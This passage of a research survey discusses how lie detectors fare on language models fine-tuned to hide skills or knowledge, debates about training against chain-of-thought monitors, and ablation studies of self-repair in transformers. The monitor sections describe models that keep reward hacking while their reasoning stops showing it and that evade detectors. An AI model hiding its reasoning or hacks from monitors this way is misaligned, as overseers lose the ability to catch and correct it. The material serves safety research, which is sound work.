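Lie detectors work less well on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. Tests in 2026 covered 13 language models fine-tuned to hide something, such as skill at mathematics or knowledge of the user's gender. Three detectors that read activations or word probabilities had median balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on lies and on truths) of 50%, 52% and 65%, against 81% to 85% when the original models lied on instruction. One of the three still worked well when a model was told to show the same hidden behaviour, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have made the detector fail.

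A fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, scored 82%. The comparison favours this detector, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models knew the truth. Still, the result suggests why many researchers want to keep written reasoning out of training.

### Keeping monitors only for watching

Some researchers think developers should never train against a monitor of a model's reasoning or internal activity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that penalising the bad thoughts a detector finds rewards both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final output and reserve everything else for detecting misbehaviour.

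John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training on human ratings of final outputs, because such training also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), which collects arguments on both sides, calls this position consistent but takes the view that training on outputs has made current models better behaved.

Restricting training to outputs may not fully protect the reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* suggests that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's mainly because Anthropic's models do not sharply separate reasoning from answers. What they learn about how answers should look could then carry over to their reasoning.

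One reason to monitor a model's reasoning without training against the monitor is that such training could make the reasoning less informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe readable reasoning as a useful but fragile opportunity and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a monitor with access to the reasoning can catch far more reward hacking than one given only actions and outputs. When the researchers included the monitor's output in the reward, light training made agents more capable and better behaved. With more training, the agents kept hacking, but their reasoning no longer showed it.

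Matt MacDermott gives a numerical argument for using a detector to select models instead of training them. Suppose 90% of the available training methods produce a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developers'. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but training can easily get around it. If developers put the test into training, every model learns to pass and the chance that a model is aligned stays at 10%. If they keep the test out of training and discard every model that fails, the chance that a remaining model is aligned is

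$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

Only 18% of the models pass, so developers would have to train between five and six for each one they keep. The 10% figure is based on the assumption that getting around the test is always easier than becoming aligned. In the DolusChat experiment, that was true for most GRPO models with a weak detector, but not for those with a strong one.

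### Training with some monitors and holding others back

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replies that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. He thinks experiments should settle whether internal activity is a worse stand-in than outputs. Internal activity may even help where outputs are ambiguous, for example by showing whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

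Bronson Schoen answers that it is important to have a detector that training has not touched. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning and the activations, but if they train on the activations and stop seeing bad ones, they may have no independent way to find out why. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any method that improves their products unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, which he considers the wrong burden of proof.

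Nanda thinks a held-out detector is possible even then, because a more complex probe, or one for a different concept, may still work after training defeats a simple probe. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe during the run, because they could leave the model with activations that no probe can read easily. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards.

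A second detector adds more when its mistakes differ from those of the first. In MacDermott's example, a second test of equal quality with independent errors would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 50% to 90%, while one that misses exactly the same models would leave it at 50%. Two probes trained on the same examples of lying are therefore a weak safeguard. A probe and a large model that reads transcripts seem a better pair, because they performed so differently in the 2026 tests.

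What training penalises also matters. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites experiments by Kaufmann and colleagues, who split the reward into a term for the final output and a term for the reasoning. When the output term rewarded something that the reasoning term penalised, training made the reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour. Google's accident fits this description, since the model was rewarded for hacking but not for mentioning it. The researchers expected no harm from a reasoning term unrelated to the output term, and a benefit from one that agreed with it. So rewarding reasoning for being easy to read is probably safer than penalising it for admitting to a hack.

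Developers can also respond to a detected hack without penalizing the model, by repairing the task that allowed it or dropping the example from the training data. Repairing the task removes the gain from cheating, which makes honesty easier to learn. Dropping examples is less reliable, because hacks that the detector misses stay in the data and are still rewarded. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours using some monitors in training, but mainly against careless work and reward hacking. The essay recommends not deploying a model if a monitor shows it scheming against its developers.

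Keeping monitors out of training is not enough to keep written reasoning informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what the reasoning contains. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more capable. Developers who use written reasoning only for monitoring may therefore still need other detectors, and the 2026 results suggest that those do not yet work reliably on models trained to lie.

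## What happens when parts of a trained language model are removed

Most of the experiments so far tracked a designer-supplied part through training, but a trained language model also contains working parts that formed during training. Researchers can remove one of these parts, which is called ablation, leave the other weights unchanged, and measure how much worse the model's answer gets. The drop is often smaller than the part's own contribution would suggest, because other components compensate for the removal. This makes ablation results harder to interpret, and it raises the question of whether a network would compensate in the same way for the loss of a supplied part.

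### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The best-known case is a small language task in which a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out this task. They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name because the scores are logarithmic. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

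The circuit they found has 26 heads, and its main steps are simple:

- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of later heads away from John.
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Three heads do most of the name moving. Two others, the negative name movers, attend to the same name but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two may help by making the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong answer produces a very large loss.

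To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The average still indicates that a name belongs at this point, but not which name is right. Setting outputs to zero instead gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average value.

Removing all three name movers at once lowered the score difference by only 5%, when it should have ruined the model's performance. Other heads now made larger direct contributions to the right answer, meaning contributions that don't pass through later components. Wang and colleagues named eight of them backup name movers, using a somewhat arbitrary cut-off of at least a 2% direct contribution. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the removal, while another mostly copied the wrong name. The two negative heads also opposed the right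 answer less, and one began to support it.

The 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the model's score difference, but removing certain heads can affect this circuit and the full model differently. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would produce such a gap, and for some sets the two differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original score difference. The full model evidently had other ways to do the task that the circuit left out.

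One suspected cause of the backups is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network at each step. A network trained this way benefits from having more than one component that can do the same job.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this explanation on a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they recorded how much every layer directly contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt and recorded the contributions again. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they repeated this with replacement outputs from 15 different prompts.

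For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution. The drop should have been at least that large, since later layers also lose information they might need. In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. The other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. The researchers named the later attention layer's increased contribution after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

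In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. If a layer directly added 2 points to the right answer's score, removing it would lower the score by about 0.6. After layer 13, the average response never made up for the whole loss.

The main source of compensation changed with depth. In earlier layers, most of it came from attention. The response was most regular at layer 23, where the size of the removed contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the response across prompts. Almost all of the response there came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less, rather than from another attention layer taking over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of reduced suppression explains self-repair in general.

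This model was trained without dropout or random skipping of layers, so dropout cannot be a necessary cause of self-repair. It was therefore unclear why training would produce self-repair, since a model in normal use never loses a layer, and weights that only helped it cope with such a loss would be wasted. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent itself occasionally breaks components during training, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage, but they did not test this.

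Redundancy may also arise because extra heads speed up learning, whether or not the finished network needs them. In small transformers that Singh and colleagues trained, also without dropout, many heads learned the same task, though any one of them could have learned it alone. Learning was slower with only one head. These heads all contributed at once, however, so the result explains why a network has spare capacity better than it explains why a head contributes more after another is removed.

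### Self-repair on ordinary text

The name task and the factual prompts are narrow, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families processed ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{score} - \Delta\,\text{direct contribution}$$

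where the score is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to this score. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A typical head matters for only a small share of tokens, so Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most. In both small and large models, removing many of the later-layer heads triggered self-repair, which was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Removing the same head could trigger almost no repair on one token and so much on another that the prediction improved. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relationship to the damage caused by removal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple explanation. Model size may add to the variation, since Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes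 Brittle*, found that larger models restored less of a comparable loss on the name task.

### Normalisation and anti-erasure

Some of the heads with self-repair were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention head or MLP layer could respond. The remaining explanation was normalisation. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. If a head's output points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that is left. For a head in the last layer of such a model,

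$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\text{direct contribution}$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor offsets 0.19 of the expected loss of 0.5, without any other component taking over the head's function.

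The effect of removing a head depends on what replaces its output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens when the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on every token when they replaced it with zero. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token.

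Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough estimate. On some tokens the repair was many times the head's direct contribution, so they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging.

The second mechanism, anti-erasure, involves individual neurons in MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's score, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the measured self-repair is 0.7.

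A few neurons accounted for much of this repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of cases a single one restored at least a tenth of the removed attention head's contribution. The neuron responsible varied. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in ways that largely cancelled out.

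Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models learn to repair themselves, but the normalisation result made them more cautious. Ablation can put a model into internal states that no real text would produce and that training never prepared it for. Some self-repair may just be a side effect of these states.

The researchers also offer a more speculative account, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the answer and many layers correct whatever is still wrong with it. A later head that could copy "Mary" would then do so only if an earlier head hasn't already. Supporting this, when the researchers gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. Backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed, so they do more than replace missing heads. But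 heads that continue repeated patterns or attend to the previous token don't seem to be replaceable in this way.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Ordinary ablation is bad at finding backups, because removing a backup has little effect while the main heads still work. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure each head's effect twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

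$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid \text{main heads removed}) - E(u \mid \text{main heads present})$$

Here E(u) is the size of the change in the model's output when head u is removed. It is the variance of the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its original probability. If every score changes by the same amount, E(u) is zero, because the model's probabilities stay the same.

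The table shows invented values for three kinds of head.

| Head | Effect with main heads present | Effect with main heads removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive backup | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head that is always important | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The first column does not distinguish the backup from the irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that this problem is general, because a completely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and zero effect as an irrelevant head, so no score based on such measurements of the intact model can tell them apart. Ranking by the second column alone would place the head that is always important above the backup.

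They tested the method on the name task in GPT-2 small. They gave it the three main name movers and used it to rank the other 141 heads, including the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed. They used AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used earlier for lie detectors, to score how well the method ranked the backups above the remaining heads.

| Ranking of heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
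| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the main heads | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, with normalisation held fixed | 0.983 |

Growth ranked the backup higher in about 1,001 of the 1,064 possible pairs of a backup and another head, compared with 642 for ordinary ablation. It was less accurate at the top of the ranking, scoring 0.557 out of 1 on average precision, which rewards placing backups near the very top. The best score from the intact model was 0.098. The result with normalisation held fixed also shows that the changing divisor does not fully explain these backups.

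The result depends on removing the right heads first. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC averaged 0.40. Researchers therefore need to know the main heads already to find the backups, because causing similar damage is not enough.

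The backups also compensated for part of the loss. On the prompts in this study, removing the name movers lowered the score difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs, the score difference fell by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the increase in the backups' direct contribution, so other components presumably also compensated for some of this loss.

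Holding the eight heads with the highest growth at their normal outputs caused a larger drop, 0.90. Some heads that count as errors in the AUC may therefore be real backups that the original cut-off excluded.

The method looks less precise outside this circuit. In 12 further tests, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by their growth and by how much performance fell when they kept each head from responding. The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11 tests, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. In eight other models, adding the method's selected heads to an incomplete circuit helped more than adding random heads, but it helped more than adding the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five of the eight.

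### A response without learning

None of these ablation experiments changed the model's weights. A backup head responds to the ablation because its input, the residual stream, no longer contains the name movers' output. When the researcher restores the name movers, the original behaviour returns immediately.

A network would have to build or strengthen another route over many updates to route around a supplied part during training. Self-repair happens within a single run of a finished model, so at most it shows that a trained network may already contain another route. It is not evidence that gradient descent would build or strengthen one to avoid a supplied part.

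The components in these studies also developed together. The name movers and their backups learned to read the same signals and to write results in forms the rest of the model could use. A part that a designer adds later may have no such backup. For example, the version of Llama that Dietz and Klakow trained without a calculator multiplied so badly that it can't have had much that could replace one.

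Relearning, which requires further training, can restore far more than compensation within a single run. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, then removed the top half. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its findings that are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Without further training, the remaining neurons could compensate for almost none of the loss. Two more passes through the training data brought the score back to 0.915.

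The recovered ability had partly moved to neurons in earlier layers, which now responded more strongly to place names. Many of the neurons that took on the concept had responded to similar words before. The ranking did not always pick out the most important neurons. In DistilGPT2, another small model, removing the same number of neurons at random did more harm than removing the selected ones.

This comes closer to routing around a part, because gradient descent did change the weights. But the researchers had first removed the part, which caused large errors for training to correct. A supplied routine that stays in place and keeps giving correct answers causes no such errors.

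## Whether the compensation comes from backups or from opposition that falls away

Self-repair can come from backups, which take over a removed component's job. It can also come from counterweights, which oppose a component's signal while it is present and stop when it is removed, as the anti-erasure neurons in the previous section do.

The usual measure of self-repair cannot distinguish backups from opposition that falls away. Suppose a part adds 5 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one. The table shows the effect of removing that part from two imaginary networks.

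| Network | Other component, normally | Lead, normally | Other component, after removal | Lead, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| With a counterweight | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, removing a part worth 5 lowers the lead by only 2, so the measured self-repair is 3. The network with the backup still has a lead of 3, which in logits, the usual unit for these scores, means it favours the right answer at odds of about 20 to 1. The network with the counterweight has no lead left and can only guess, so it relied on the part completely. A designer who supplied the part and saw only the self-repair figure could easily think that this network had a second route.

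Counterweights would also explain why networks that never lose a component during training still learn self-repair. If opposition is useful in normal operation, for example to limit overconfidence, the apparent repair is a side effect.

Against the doubts of Rushing and Nanda, Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single mechanism, and that it is falling opposition.

### Turning a signal down by degrees

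Deleting a component shows how the network behaves with and without it, but not how it behaves when the component's signal is at intermediate strengths. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal's strength. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs.

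In each model, they found that much of the verdict depended on a core of one or two neurons. Giving these neurons the values they had on the partner statement cut the correct verdict's lead by 53% to 57%.

Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint, 3, doesn't favour either verdict. If the experimenter sets the neuron to some value v, the dose is

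$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{(a - a')/2}$$

where a is the neuron's normal value on the statement, a′ is its value on the partner, and m is the midpoint. In this example, λ is (v − 3)/2. A value of 5 gives a dose of +1, which is normal operation. A value of 3 gives 0, which removes the signal about the verdict, and a value of 1 gives −1, which inverts it.

Ordinary ablation also delivers a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Setting this neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond full inversion. If the two normal values had been 3.2 and 2.8, the dose would have been −15. Replacing a neuron's value with its average over the data gives a dose near 0 for most pairs, but for some pairs in the experiment the dose was as large as 5.1 in either direction. Ahmad and colleagues argue that uncontrolled doses explain some of the variation in earlier results on self-repair.

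They then measured how directions in later parts of the model responded. A direction is a fixed pattern that a neuron or part of an attention head adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. They used only the weights to choose directions that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". Of these, 81 came late enough in the model for the core to affect them.

To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they ran a swap test inside the altered model. They replaced the direction's value with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the right verdict's lead fell. The partner's value was taken with the core's signal turned down by the same amount. A positive contribution supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it.

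### A line or a switch

Ahmad and colleagues propose that a direction's contribution follows a straight line for doses between −1 and +1:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term, "own", is what the direction contributes from information it gets outside the core, and the slope γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A direction with a positive slope is called a relay, because it passes on the core's signal and weakens when that signal does. A direction with a negative slope is called a counterweight.

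One neuron in Mistral's layer 31 shows the pattern well. The table compares its fitted line with an imaginary switch that makes the same total change all at once when the dose falls below 0.

| Dose | Neuron's contribution on the fitted line | Imaginary switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| +0.5 | −0.59 | −0.79 |
| 0 | −0.39 | −0.79 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On the fitted line, the neuron's contribution changes as soon as the core's signal does. A component that responded only when the core failed would instead keep its normal value while the signal was only slightly weaker. The link between the core and the neuron must therefore already be active in the undamaged model.

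The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then took new measurements at +0.5 and −0.5. For the Mistral neuron, the new averages differed from the line by at most 2.1% of the neuron's whole range. The last column below shows R², the share of the variation in the new measurements that the lines predicted, for all directions in each model.

| Model | Directions tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | R² on new doses |
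|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| All | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | – |

Other results also suggest that the links are permanent. The same directions responded in the models before instruction tuning. Slopes also tended to be steeper when the pattern the core writes closely matched the pattern the direction reads, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model. The researchers could calculate this match from the weights alone. It does not predict whether the slope is positive or negative, and it predicts a direction's normal contribution about as well as it predicts how steep the slope is.

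The response was much larger in Gemma than in Llama. When the researchers fully inverted Gemma's core, a single neuron made up for 17% of the loss on true statements and 25% on false ones. Llama's strongest counterweight changed its contribution by less than 0.1 logits, compared with the model's normal lead of about 4. The lines may describe Llama's counterweights accurately, but these directions can't account for much compensation.

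### What a straight line leaves open

The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so almost any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues found that a gentle curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error, though the curvature was small and barely changed the slopes. Most responses level off beyond full inversion, so the researchers could not test the line by extending it. The results are good evidence against an abrupt switch in these directions, but weaker evidence against a gradual one.

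The measurements are also averages over hundreds of statements. If a neuron's response switched abruptly for every statement, but at a different dose for each, the average could still be close to a straight line.

Comparing a statement with its partner also hides some bends. For example, a neuron might stay at zero while the core is above the midpoint and rise in proportion as the core falls below it. At dose λ, its value is max(0, −λ) on the statement and max(0, λ) on the partner. The difference is −λ, which is a straight line even though the neuron's response has a sharp corner.

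A neuron with a negative slope can act much like a backup, rather than as opposition that falls away. One neuron in Mistral's layer 24 has an own contribution of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes only 0.002 in normal operation and 0.095 when the core's signal is removed. It differs from a backup only in coming on gradually, but it counts among the 52 counterweights. Most of the other counterweights do oppose the right verdict in normal operation.

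The results also depend on which directions were chosen. The selection would have excluded any backup that promotes no recognisable words about truth, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays could be different in another sample. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not rule out normally inactive components that start working only after an ablation.

### The dose test on the name task

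The researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 small's name task. Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads involved in that task, so the researchers didn't have to choose components by vocabulary. They used two of the main name movers as the core and varied the core's signal between the right name and the wrong one.

Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes, and two of the other three hardly responded. The steepest slope, −0.886, belonged to one of the negative name movers, also called a copy-suppression head because it lowers the score of the name the model is about to predict. The next steepest was −0.127.

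The last one followed a curve because it received much of the core's signal through the copy-suppression head. When the researchers added that head to the core and varied all three heads together, the curve became nearly straight and R² rose from 0.41 to 0.97.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup reported in this circuit is the release of a link that was already active. This fits the copy-suppression head well but is less convincing for the five of the seven heads that they list as backup name movers. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' direct contribution to the right name was positive even with the name movers in place, so on balance the backups had no direct opposition to release.

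Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers one after another, and the backups' response grew with each removal. The response is therefore gradual, as Ahmad and colleagues say, but this does not distinguish a backup from a counterweight, because both can respond gradually.

The dose test also changes only part of what a name mover does. At a dose of 0, the core is halfway between its outputs for the two names, but it still carries whatever those outputs have in common. If backups activate only when there is a sign that no earlier head has copied a name, as Rushing and Nanda suggested, the dose test could miss them. The signal that an earlier head has copied a name may be the same for both names, so it would remain at every dose and keep the backups inactive. Removing the name movers completely would remove that signal.

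### Adding up a repair

In their 2026 work on model size, Gupta and colleagues took a different approach to the name task. They removed the heads that retrieve the right name and calculated how much each kind of response offset the loss:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

- H, the harm, is how far the right name's lead falls.
- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the removed heads had made to that lead.
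- R, the released suppression, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract from the lead than before.
- B, the backup response, is the change in the direct contributions of all other attention heads and MLP layers.
- N is the rest of the change, which comes from normalisation.

The total repair is R + B + N. This equation holds by definition, so the experiment can only show how large each term is.

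In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, backup from other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so. The copy-suppression heads normally subtract 0.41 logits, about 9% of the lead, so the 0.32 was more than three-quarters of their suppression, and they had little left to release. When Gupta and colleagues removed 20 or more heads, the backup response was at least twice the released suppression.

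The name "backup response" can mislead because B covers everything except the removed heads and the identified copy-suppression heads. If an MLP neuron normally opposes the right name and opposes it less after the removal, the change counts toward B even though the neuron is a counterweight. The 0.51 logits are therefore an upper limit on the backups' net contribution only if nothing else in B became less helpful. Some components probably did, which would offset part of the backups' gain.

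### Larger models restore less

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Ten retrieval heads contribute more in some models than in others, so they compared the models at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits, estimating the results from nearby measurements. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, so its lead ended slightly higher than before. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12.

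They repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts with a deficit of about 0.8 logits. The table splits the backup response into attention heads and MLP layers.

| Model | Deficit | Released suppression | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
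| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The decline is fairly abrupt. The three smaller models restored the whole deficit or slightly more, while the three larger ones restored between a third and a half. The smaller models also differed in how they recovered. Released suppression accounted for most of the recovery at 410M but none at 1B or 1.4B, where other attention heads accounted for almost all of it. Because there was only one training run per size, some of these differences could be chance variation between runs.

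Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot the right name's lead and then correct it. In the four smallest models, the lead was higher partway through than at the output, so later layers must have reduced it. The two largest models showed no such peak. Copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the 410M model, a quarter of the lead, but only 0.2 in the 12B model. The larger model therefore has less suppression that could fall away.

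The researchers also looked at earlier stages of training in four of the models and found that overshoot and suppression tended to develop together. They did not test whether changing one would change the other. The overshoot also depends on how they measured the lead, since it disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name.

Larger models still have protective responses. In the 12B model, the researchers selected the 34 heads that supplied most of the positive attention response and held them at their normal outputs after the damage. This increased the harm by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the other attention heads was only 0.07. Gains in some heads may largely cancel losses in others, but the researchers did not test this.

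### Other models and compression

The ablation results from OPT, a family of language models from Meta, confirm the decline in released suppression but do not clearly show a decline in repair as a whole. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, released suppression offset less of the loss as the models grew from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In the largest model, the copy-suppression heads subtracted slightly more after the damage than before. This comparison leaves out the other responses, and both the smallest and the largest OPT models showed substantial total repair when the researchers removed more heads.

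Gupta and colleagues also damaged the retrieval heads by quantisation, which saves memory by rounding weights. They rounded these heads' weights to 4 bits, or at most 16 levels, and chose the number of heads to bring the deficit close to 0.5 logits. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in OPT. The increase in Pythia was uneven, and two of the middle-sized models never reached the intended deficit.

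Pruning gave more mixed results. The researchers removed half of the attention heads in each Pythia model. Repair declined with model size when the removed heads included many of the strongest retrieval heads, but varied around zero with no clear trend when the heads were chosen at random. Pruning can remove backups as well as retrieval heads, so less repair is to be expected.

The quantisation results are the stronger evidence for an effect of size because their direction is the same in both families. But both compression tests left the copy-suppression heads intact. Compressing a whole model would damage those heads too, which could change how much suppression the model can release.

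### Whether counterweights could explain the rest

Both groups found released suppression, using different models and methods, so it is clearly part of self-repair. They disagree about how much of the repair it explains. Ahmad and colleagues treat self-repair in general as the release of existing links, but in GPT-2 XL the copy-suppression heads supplied only a third of the repair. In Pythia-1B they supplied none, and other attention heads more than made up for the deficit.

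These other heads might still be responding through fixed links, but another test by Gupta and colleagues makes a direct link unlikely. They removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected later heads and left it in place for the rest of the model. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as they would if they read the retrieval heads directly. The backup heads, on average, did not increase their contribution. They seem to respond to changes that removing the retrieval heads causes elsewhere in the model.

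An indirect link could still be fixed and linear. In GPT-2 small, one head's response to the core seemed nonlinear only because the core's signal reached it through another head. A backup head in Pythia might likewise respond in proportion to some intermediate component.

Pythia-1B also shows how the responses depend on each other. One head accounted for at least 90% of the positive attention response. When the researchers held this head at its normal output, the model still restored the whole deficit, and harm rose only from −0.23 to −0.13. When they also held the copy-suppression heads, harm rose to 0.82, about the size of the deficit.

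So the copy-suppression heads released almost no suppression when the other head could respond, but apparently released a great deal when it could not. This is probably because they suppress the right name whenever the model is about to predict it, whichever heads produce that prediction. If another head restores the prediction, they keep suppressing it. The size of each term in the equation therefore depends on what the other components are doing, and released suppression can be small even when there was much available to release.

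That head in Pythia-1B would be a good subject for a dose test, because it produces so much of the compensation alone. Neither group has tried this. The test would need to reduce the retrieval heads' whole output in small steps, not just the part that distinguishes the two names. If the head responded in proportion from the first step on each individual prompt, a fixed link would explain the response, but if it did nothing until most of the signal was gone, it would be a backup that switches on.

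## How to measure dependence on a supplied part

An experimenter who removes one component can draw the wrong conclusion whenever another component can do the same job. In the simplest case, a network can reach the right answer through either the supplied part or one other route. The table gives the network's score, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right), under four ways of combining the two routes.

| Supplied part | Other route | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half | Supplied part unused |
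|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removed | Working | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
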